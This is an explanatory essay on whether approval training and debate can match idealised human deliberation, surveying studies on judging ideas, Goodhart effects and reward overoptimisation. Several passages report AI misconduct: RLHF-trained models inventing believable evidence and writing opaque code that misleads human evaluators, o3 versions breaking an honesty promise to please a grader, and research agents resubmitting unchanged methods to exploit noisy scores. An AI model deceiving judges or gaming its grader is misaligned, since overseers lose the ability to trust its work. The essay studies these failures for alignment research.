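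Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, using 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the main claim performed at chance. With two levels of argument, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But Ought had chosen the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, and the same procedure gave 55% with no argument at all. Two other reasonable-looking rules gave accuracies of 59% and 55% with two levels of argument. Different people judging the same step also disagreed widely.

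The mistakes show how context gets lost. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short quotation. Under one rule, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them they failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence. The second expert often couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing.

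Letting the second expert explain the problem in words would probably have helped. Even so, these participants had an easier job than the people in HCH. They only had to check trees that experts had found after reading the whole review, so the experiment tested the weak version of the hypothesis. It found modest and fragile support on single-page texts. Ought hoped that deeper trees would do better, but its results did not show whether two levels were better than one.

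### Teams of AI agents

Language models have since made it cheap to run large teams of identical workers. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic described a lead model that plans a search and gives parts of it to other models working in parallel. On the company's internal test of research tasks, the team did about 90% better than a single copy of the lead model, but it used about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat. Anthropic found that such teams were less suited to tasks whose parts depend on one another in many ways, including most programming.

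*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu, Park et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team and found a similar divide. On financial analysis, where agents can work on different parts at the same time, a team with a coordinator did about 80% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Some of this loss would not carry over to HCH, because the agents in each team used part of a fixed budget to communicate with each other.

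Very long chains of small steps can work if someone supplies the method. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo, Dailey and colleagues, 2025) used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. Each model call chose a single move, and several calls voted on every move until one option was far enough ahead. The moves chosen this way contained no mistakes. This is good evidence that small errors need not ruin a huge tree. But the models were given the strategy in their instructions, so they didn't have to work out how to split up the problem, and voting would not help against an argument that fools most of the voters.

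In these teams, a lead model usually sees the whole question and keeps track of the plan, which makes its job easier than that of a person in HCH who sees only one fragment. But human experts could probably have split up many problems better than the models of 2025 did. The results are therefore better evidence about which tasks can be divided than about how well people would do. Gathering and comparing information divides well, but long reasoning in which each step depends on the last does not, and Yudkowsky's challenge is about that kind of reasoning.

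## Can a judge recognise good ideas that no human would have produced?

Approval training can beat HCH only if judges can recognise good ideas they would not have had themselves. Hubinger's case that they can rests on the "standard maxim" that behaviour is easier to evaluate than to produce. How much this helps depends on how good the judge is and how many ideas the judge can choose from.

### Choosing the best of many

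Suppose a model proposes n explanations for the result of the stroke trial. Each has a true quality q, and across the model's proposals q follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge cannot see q, and instead gives each proposal an approval score:

a = r × q + √(1 − r²) × e

Here e is the judge's error, which is independent of q and follows the same bell curve, and r is the correlation between approval and quality. A judge with r = 1 is perfect, and one with r = 0 is guessing.

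Under these assumptions, the best estimate of a proposal's quality is r times its approval score. If the judge keeps the proposal with the highest score, then:

expected quality of the winner = r × (expected highest of n draws from the bell curve)

| Number of proposals | Perfect judge (r = 1) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.97 |

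A judge with r = 0.5 is not very good, and would pick the better of two random proposals only two times in three. (The general formula is ½ + arcsin(r)/π.) But if the judge chooses from 1,000 proposals, the winner will on average be better than about 95% of what the model produces. With nearly 600 proposals, this judge does as well as a perfect judge with only ten, so a large supply of ideas can make up for mediocre judgment.

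Suppose HCH would write an answer one standard deviation better than the model's average proposal. A judge with r = 0.5 could match it by choosing from about 27 proposals. If HCH's answer were two standard deviations better, the judge would need almost 20,000, because the expected maximum grows more and more slowly as proposals are added. The judge does not need to be able to write the winning proposal in either case.

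The calculation assumes that the model does not learn what fools the judge. If it does, the highest scores will go disproportionately to persuasive mistakes, and the formula no longer holds. The formula also uses the same r for every proposal. People learn to judge ideas from those they have already encountered, so r might be 0.5 for familiar explanations and close to zero for strange ones. That would remove most of the advantage over HCH, since the strange ideas are the ones HCH would miss.

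The proposals also have to differ from each other, because halving the variation in their quality halves the gain from choosing among them. Current models' research ideas are less varied than people's. When models are given the titles and summaries of the earlier work that probably inspired a published paper, they tend to suggest connecting existing lines of research or combining methods. The human papers are spread more evenly across different ways of finding a gap in the research and filling it.

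### Is judging generally easier?

Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, has argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Football fans can see which team is playing better, though few of them could play at that level. Someone buying a phone can compare two models without being able to build either. Reviewers often disagree about scientific papers, but reviewing a paper takes hours rather than the months needed to produce it. Leike expects alignment research to be similar, so he thinks AI systems could do much of it while people evaluate the results. Christiano has likewise said that verification is much easier than generation in practically every area of research and development.

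John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that people who say checking is easier than solving are generalising from a special kind of problem. Computer scientists call a problem NP if anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. Many NP problems seem very hard to solve, but they are easy to check by definition, and other problems can be the opposite. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. The programmer can write something simple, but the checker has to deal with any program that arrives. A judge of AI-written research likewise has to deal with whatever the AI writes.

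Wentworth's everyday example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm outdoor air into the building through other gaps. A second hose would largely solve the problem. Single-hose models still sell well and get good reviews, because buyers notice the cold air coming out of the machine but not the warm air coming in elsewhere. Similarly, Leike's phone buyer can compare only what a buyer notices.

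Judges can protect themselves by rejecting anything that is hard to check. They could require a proof that each program stops, or an experiment that could refute each research idea. Approval training would then find only ideas that someone can make a checkable case for. Those ideas still include a great deal of mathematics and engineering that nobody has thought of.

Judges may not be able to recognise good new ideas in much of philosophy. Wei Dai has argued for years that people don't understand what makes a philosophical argument correct, and so cannot tell when they have found the right answer. A mathematician can check a proof line by line and be finished, but a philosophical argument may look sound until someone thinks of a counterargument, and nobody knows when the counterarguments have run out. Wentworth has a similar worry about conceptual alignment research. He argues that people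 who don't understand a problem well enough to work on it will struggle to tell which of an AI's solutions are good, just as someone who knows nothing about building struggles to choose a builder.

If Dai is right, the problem affects HCH too. The people in the tree have to decide which arguments to pursue and which of their helpers' answers to believe, so if they cannot recognise good philosophy, the tree will rarely produce any. The problem is probably worse for approval training, because it searches through many more bad arguments, some of which will look better than the good ones.

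Leike's examples mostly come from areas where judges get feedback. A match ends with a score, and someone who buys a phone learns how good it is by using it for years. This suggests that people judge well where they have often learned whether they were right, but philosophers seldom get that feedback.

### Move 37

Go players get plenty of feedback because every game has a winner, but the best of them still misjudged one of the game's most famous new ideas. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. By AlphaGo's estimate, a human would have played its move 37 in the second game about one time in ten thousand.

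Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) recall in *MONA* that the move baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder. After the game, experts understood that it was brilliant. If the program had learned from experts' approval of each move, it would have learned not to play this one. It could discover the move because its training rewarded it for winning.

Few tasks have a reward as reliable as winning at Go. When the reward may be wrong, a strategy that people can't understand could be a good one they have missed, or a bad one that scores well because it leads to a situation nobody designed the reward for. Farquhar and colleagues warn that people will not always be able to tell which it is, or even notice that they need to.

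One group of researchers compares the strategies that experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Their method keeps the system within that area by rewarding it for plans that an overseer expects to work, regardless of how those plans turn out. They accept that the system would then never learn very good strategies that are incomprehensible. A weaker version of this limit applies to approval training in general. The model can surprise its judge, but only with ideas whose merits the judge can recognise before scoring them.

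How many such ideas a judge can recognise depends on how much work goes into the judging. Farquhar and colleagues would let overseers use prediction markets, tournaments or entire research projects to decide on a score, and the system could explain its plan first. A Go expert with an hour and a strong program could have explored what might follow move 37 and probably would have concluded that it was good. The players' first reaction shows that an unaided expert judging quickly would have rejected the move, but it does not prove that humans could not have recognised its value.

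### When results keep the score

The best evidence that AI systems can produce better ideas than experts comes from research problems on which a computer can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper and train the model for about half an hour. It then received a score for how far the method had moved the model towards perfect behaviour on several benchmarks. The agents could see each other's results, and the researchers disqualified any method that damaged the model's general abilities.

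The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten problems, the best method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

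Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the contest as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and the humans 20%. The 20% seems to be an average over all the human ideas, and the best of them closed more than half of the gap.

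Taking the best of 150 is appropriate for a test of selection, though, because that choice is what is being tested. The benchmark scores were noisy, but choosing by them still found methods that worked on other tests. The agents also tried to exploit the noise. In 26 of 1,601 attempts, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier result, which in the formula means drawing a new e without changing q.

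It is less clear that the agents had ideas no human would have had. They mostly followed the published literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. The range of methods stayed the same or narrowed slightly as the scores improved, so the agents did well by refining a few familiar approaches. They performed about the same in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

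In two further runs, on sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues let the agents pursue a method only if a language model rated it novel enough. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. On the benchmarks the agents were optimising, the more original methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones. In separate, open-ended conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, the more original method for power seeking did much better than the ordinary one, but the more original method for sycophancy did worse. Unusual ideas can therefore be good, but in this case an experiment was needed to identify the good ones.

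In two other studies from 2026, AI systems also outperformed experts on problems with a clear measure of success. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models design experiments and learn from the results. The model under test chose the experiments and a separate coding agent carried them out, so that programming skill would not affect the score. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much experimental computing as the best human attempt to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The size of the computing advantage is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37 times), but the whole interval favours the model.

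These studies used benchmarks or experiments to identify the good ideas. They did not test whether a person could have picked out those ideas by reading the proposals.

### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

Researchers usually have to choose between ideas before testing them, and an overseer scoring an AI's proposals would often have to do the same. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how well people and models do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

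Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher had the same preference only 53% of the time. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences about which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, and these made up fewer than a fifth of the total.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which more careful reading could fix. In 23% of cases, they expected different results, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and these disagreements may last until someone runs the experiment. In another 21%, they gave different weights to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success.

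Agreement of 53% sounds hopeless for selection, but it need not be. In the best-of-n model, two judges who each have r = 0.3 and make independent errors would agree on about 53% of pairs. One such judge, choosing from 1,000 proposals, would still find one that was about a standard deviation better than average. Combining judges would help much more. If k judges make independent errors, the correlation between their average score and true quality is:

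r ÷ √(r² + (1 − r²)/k)

For ten judges with r = 0.3, this gives about 0.7, and the expected quality of the best of 1,000 proposals rises from 0.97 to about 2.3. A large group of assisted humans could therefore be a good judge even if each member is a poor one.

All of this depends on the judges' errors being independent. If all the judges are impressed by the same kind of bad idea, they will agree more often without being more accurate, and adding judges will not correct the mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives reasons to expect shared errors in alignment research: human researchers share biases, AI agents share weights and training data, and different studies rely on the same assumptions and methods. Someone who treats these studies as independent evidence could badly misjudge whether the next generation of AI agents is safe, even if no single study is wrong.

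Models could also serve as judges, but they did worse than people on the same proposals. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the rest did no better than chance. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this.

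A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to judge the proposals. The reader estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each, including discussion, and said that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and could not search the web. Reasoning effort does seem to matter, since Fable 5 scored only 48% when set to think briefly. But even at maximum effort, no model came close to the researchers' 77%.

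It is tempting to conclude that models can produce good research but cannot recognise it, which would turn the usual maxim upside down. The results do not quite support that. TASTE's correct answers are researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so a model could disagree with the researchers and be right. In Sherburn's test, the models also saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, whereas in TASTE they had only the text. (Other researchers have had people carry out research ideas and then score them again, which gives a better test of the first impressions.)

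Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found that when models judged their own output against better human work, they preferred their own. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and tended to settle for their first attempt.

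In a comparison with HCH, this bias is worse than random error. A model judge that favours its own kind of work would rank an approval-trained system above a tree of humans even if the tree's answers were better. Neither more proposals nor more copies of the same judge would correct the bias. During training, the bias would steer the system away from the better answers that people write.

Developers can look for such biases wherever they can find out the right answer. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using AI agents to do a large amount of empirical research on how to evaluate research, whether by examining the finished work or the process that produced it. For example, developers could hide the results of completed experiments, ask judges to predict which ideas had worked, and keep the judging methods that did best. People might then have good reason to trust a verdict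 on an idea that none of them could have had. But they would still be assuming that methods that work on questions with known answers also work on other questions, and philosophy has few known answers to test them on.

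## When does selection for approval favour convincing but flawed arguments?

If a judge's errors are spread evenly over good and bad proposals, choosing the most approved proposal helps, and choosing from a larger number helps more. This stops being true when a few proposals are bad in a way that judges like. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Approval is a measure of quality, and approval training makes it the target.

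### A few bad candidates

Suppose again that a model proposes explanations for the result of the stroke trial, and that 99% of its proposals are ordinary. Their approval scores follow the standard bell curve and correlate at 0.5 with true quality, so the expected quality of a proposal is half its approval score. The other 1% rest on a statistical mistake that makes the trial look unusually clear. Judges give each of these a 4, a score that only about 3 in 100,000 ordinary proposals exceed. Their true quality is −2, worse than about 98% of ordinary proposals.

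If a flawed proposal is among the n candidates, it almost always wins. The expected quality of the winner is therefore roughly:

0.99ⁿ × ½ × (expected highest of n draws from the bell curve) − 2 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

The first part covers the cases where all n candidates are ordinary, and the second covers the rest.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one is flawed | Winner's approval | Winner's true quality |
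|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 26% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 63% | 3.5 | −0.8 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 4.0 | −1.9 |

Picking the most-approved proposal from a small number improves quality somewhat. But the most-approved of 100 proposals is much worse on average than one picked at random. Without the flawed 1%, its average quality would have been 1.25. Approval rises steadily all the way down the table, so anyone who looks only at approval will miss the decline in quality.

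Testing the judge beforehand would give little warning. On random pairs of proposals, this judge picks the better one about 65% of the time, down from 67% without flawed proposals. The correlation between approval and quality over all proposals falls from 0.5 to 0.38, which still looks useful. A developer who put 0.38 into the simple formula for choosing the best of many would expect a gain of almost 1 from 100 candidates, but would get a loss of 0.8.

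The outcome depends on how common flawed proposals are and how many candidates the search considers. If only one in 10,000 were flawed, quality would peak at about 1.35, with about 500 candidates. In both cases, quality peaks while the chance that the pool contains a flawed proposal is still below 10%. A person in HCH who simply writes down an answer takes one draw, so if 1% of proposals are flawed, their answer is flawed only 1% of the time.

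Limiting the search helps only if the limit suits how common flawed proposals are. Quantilisation, which Wei Dai suggested, would almost always choose a flawed proposal here if it picked at random from the top 1% by approval. Picking at random from the top 10% would give an average quality of about 0.6, slightly better than the best of ten. But a developer who did not know how common flawed proposals were would not know which cutoff to use.

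A large enough search would mostly solve the problem in this example. With 100,000 candidates, the best ordinary proposal usually scores above 4, and the winner's expected quality recovers to about 2. That happens only because every flawed proposal scores exactly 4. If some flawed arguments are more convincing than others, a larger search will also find more convincing flawed arguments.

### Why training is worse than sampling

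Choosing the best of 100 answers doesn't change the model, but training makes answers like the chosen one more common. If each round of training triples the odds of a flawed answer, its share grows from 1% to 45% in four rounds and 71% in five. After five rounds, a user will usually get a flawed answer even if the model generates only one.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this growth with an equation inspired by population genetics. A behaviour's spread depends on how common it is before reinforcement learning and on its "selective advantage", which is how many standard deviations its rewards lie above those of the alternatives. While the advantage stays the same, the odds of the behaviour grow by a constant factor per step. The model's developers fitted the equation's one learning constant on a single training run. They could then predict whether a given misbehaviour would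 become more or less common under different reward functions, using only measurements taken before training.

This is promising for flaws that developers know about. For example, they could measure how often a model invents statistics and how much the judge favours invented statistics, then fix the reward before training starts. It helps less with flaws that nobody has noticed, because nobody can count the answers that contain them.

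Training also searches much harder than the number of answers per question suggests. If a run samples a million answers, a trick that the model uses once in 100,000 answers will appear about ten times. If the trick works on many kinds of question, rewarding it on one kind can make it more common on all of them. In approval-based amplification, a flaw that spreads in one round will also appear more often in the advice the next judge receives.

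### Overoptimising a learned judge

Researchers first carefully measured the rise and fall of true quality using artificial judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a large reward model, a network that scores answers, and treated its scores as the true quality. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers for a small model's score and checked how the large model scored them.

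As the optimisation went on, the true score rose and then fell. For choosing the best of n answers, this equation fitted the results well:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues found the equation using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d.

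Gao and colleagues thought the main cause of the fall was that the search reached answers for which the judge's rules of thumb no longer worked. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the examples a reward model learned from, so it learns to reward length and then favours answers that are far too long. Random error alone would not explain the fall. If approval were quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, a higher approval score would always mean higher expected quality, as it does for the ordinary proposals in the stroke example. Winners would be worse than their scores suggested, but stronger selection would never lower their expected quality.

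They distinguished this from two other ways Goodhart's law can operate. Length might correlate with quality only because well-informed writers produce both, in which case selecting long answers adds words without adding information. Or a model might deliberately manipulate its judge. They did not expect their models to be capable of such manipulation, and warned that their equations might no longer hold once models were.

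Improving the judge, by using a larger reward model or more comparisons, raised the peak and made the fall gentler, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model did not exploit the judge more than a smaller one, which is mildly reassuring, but the experiments covered only two sizes.

More recent work shows how slowly extra data pays off. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, showed that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as:

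√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is how far the optimised model may move from the original, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the best achievable gain closely followed √log M, though log M fitted almost as well. Under the √log M law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best achievable gain by only about 41%.

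The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels. But that noise was random, so it averaged out over many comparisons. If people consistently prefer a certain kind of bad argument, more comparisons will train the reward model to score it higher. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up did not capture this gap between what people choose and what they really want.

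### Training that misleads people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired online, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own tests.

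For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people relied on a few simple tests. This crude rule predicted the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as another person's verdicts did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

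| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not being lazy.

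The models' mistakes were harder to see after training. The original reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and some of the evidence it invented was nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained model argued consistently and invented more believable statistics. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their tests. One program from a trained model passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the evaluator's first one.

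When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The judges were weak, however. They had three minutes, which is not long enough to read a 5,000-token passage carefully, and they started with error rates above 40% on questions with only two answers. The programming rewardqualified the model only for passing two easy tests, and a developer could easily have used more. The models had only 7 billion parameters and are far behind current ones. The experiment is good evidence that approval and correctness can diverge when judges are hurried, but it does not show how often this happens when judges have hours, tools and capable assistants.

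*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) is a much larger study, in which almost 77,000 people talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to reduce accuracy. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, and people can't check many claims at once during a conversation.

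That study measured changes in people's political attitudes, whereas a judge in approval training decides whether an answer is good. The two are close if the judge has no better test than whether the answer convinces them. It would be a mistake to conclude that falsehood is generally more persuasive, though, and what counts as the better argument can depend on how one asks. In an experiment on 145 moral and other subjective questions, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that models won more debates when defending the position they had favoured beforehand. But when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those for the opposite position as clearer and more relevant. A developer who rewarded clarity and relevance might therefore encourage models to argue for things they would otherwise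 reject. (These questions had no correct answers, so the experiment could not test which kind of reward leads to the truth.)

### Models that aim at the verdict

In the cases so far, a model could produce flawed arguments because similar ones had scored well before. More worryingly, it may work out what the judge will approve and aim for that. It could then find the judge's blind spots on new tasks, even if training had never rewarded exploiting them. In the stroke example, flawed proposals would no longer be a random 1%, because the model would be looking for them.

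This is hard to detect from behaviour, because a model that optimises for its grader's approval and one that optimises for doing the task properly act identically whenever the grader rewards doing the task properly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) therefore gave two copies of a model different beliefs about their graders by training each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Any difference in behaviour between the copies then showed whose preferences influenced the model more.

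They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

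The same trend appeared in harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The balance changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so it is unlikely that later versions had just become more responsive to everything they read. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the right authority each time on a set of short programming tasks.

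Reading a model's reasoning would not always reveal this tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

It is not clear how general the result is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or o3's training may have been unusual. A model trained on human approval of essays might also behave differently, because the graders in o3's run were automated and Højmark and colleagues used coding tasks.

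Researchers have begun to work out when reward-seeking should spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They have tested it on different models and training set-ups, and they aim to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

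A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that varied training can favour reasoning about what the grader wants. A trick for passing one kind of programming test earns reward only on that kind, whereas asking what the grader wants can earn reward on every task. As tasks become more varied, each specialised trick gets less practice, but the general habit gets just as much. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start. This is awkward for approval training, because developers want varied tasks to make the model generally useful. But variety also limits the influence of any single flaw in one judge, so whether it helps overall depends on how similar the judges' weaknesses are.

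### Can judges refuse what they do not understand?

A natural reply is that judges need not reward an argument just because they can't find anything wrong with it. They could reject anything they don't understand, and a model trained to imitate them could reject anything too different from what they have seen before. (An opponent that points out flaws is another possible remedy.)

This can work very well. Suppose in the stroke example it removes 95% of the flawed proposals, along with half of the ordinary ones. With 100 candidates, the winner's expected quality rises from −0.8 to almost 1. Removing half the ordinary proposals does little harm, because the other half usually contains one nearly as good as the best.

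Refusing proposals that judges can't follow does much more harm if they include the best ones. Approval training would then be limited, like HCH, to ideas that people can follow. An expert who refused any Go move they could not understand would have refused AlphaGo's move 37. Suppose that convincing proposals the judge can't follow have a true quality of 4 if they are right and −2 if they are flawed, while the best ordinary proposal has a true quality of about 1.25 if there are 100 candidates. Accepting the proposals the judge can't follow is then better on average only if more than about 54% of them are right.

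That threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If the right proposals were breakthroughs worth 20, accepting them all would be worthwhile even if only 15% were right. If the right ones were worth 4 and the flawed ones −20, at least 89% would have to be right. Scepticism therefore makes most sense where a mistake could be disastrous, and least where failures do little harm and successes are valuable, as in early-stage research. But judges would need to know what share of such proposals are right, which they can't learn by reading them.

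Scepticism also protects against some kinds of flaw better than others. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, rejecting unreadable programs would have removed one of the trained model's main advantages. Requiring complete confidence would have helped too, because evaluators who wrongly accepted the trained model's programs were mostly only 75% confident. In the reading task, however, training increased the number of wrong answers that people accepted with 100% confidence. The arguments for those answers seemed perfectly clear, so a rule of rejecting obscure arguments would not have excluded them.

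*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025), a small study with models from the GPT-4 era, found that people were more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI had made them. But general suspicion lowers approval of good arguments as well as bad ones. It would be better to tell judges what to check. If Wen and colleagues' evaluators had looked up every quotation in the passage, they would have caught the invented ones, though this would have taken much more than three minutes. They would still have missed genuine quotations that the model had chosen selectively.

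## What does theory say about debate as a match for ideal deliberation?

In a debate, each side points out flaws in the other's argument, and the judge may recognise a flaw they could not have found themselves. Irving and colleagues argued that if both sides play perfectly, the judge can settle questions far harder than any they could settle alone, and about as hard as those a tree of cooperating humans could settle. Researchers have since mostly studied how much of this holds when the debaters have limited computing power and the judge makes mistakes.

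### How far could debate extend a judge's reach?

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in "polynomial time", meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go if both players play perfectly. Most experts believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

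Irving and colleagues treat the judge as a polynomial-time program, which can answer questions in P on its own. If an AI proposes answers with evidence for the judge to check, the judge can answer questions in NP. Letting a second AI object takes this one step further, to questions where the right answer is the one that survives every possible objection. Each extra exchange adds another step, and debates whose length grows polynomially with the length of the question reach PSPACE.

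In one example, Alice claims that there are 12 primes up to 32. There are 11, but the judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime.

1. Alice says that 6 of the primes lie between 1 and 16 and 6 between 17 and 32. Bob disputes the second figure, which should be 5.
2. Alice says that there are 3 between 17 and 24 and 3 between 25 and 32. Bob disputes the second figure, which should be 2.
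3. Alice says that there is 1 between 25 and 28 and 2 between 29 and 32. Bob disputes the first figure, which should be 0.
4. Alice says that there are none in 25–26 and 1 in 27–28. Bob disputes the second figure.
5. Alice says that 27 is prime. The judge finds that 27 is 3 × 9, and Alice loses.

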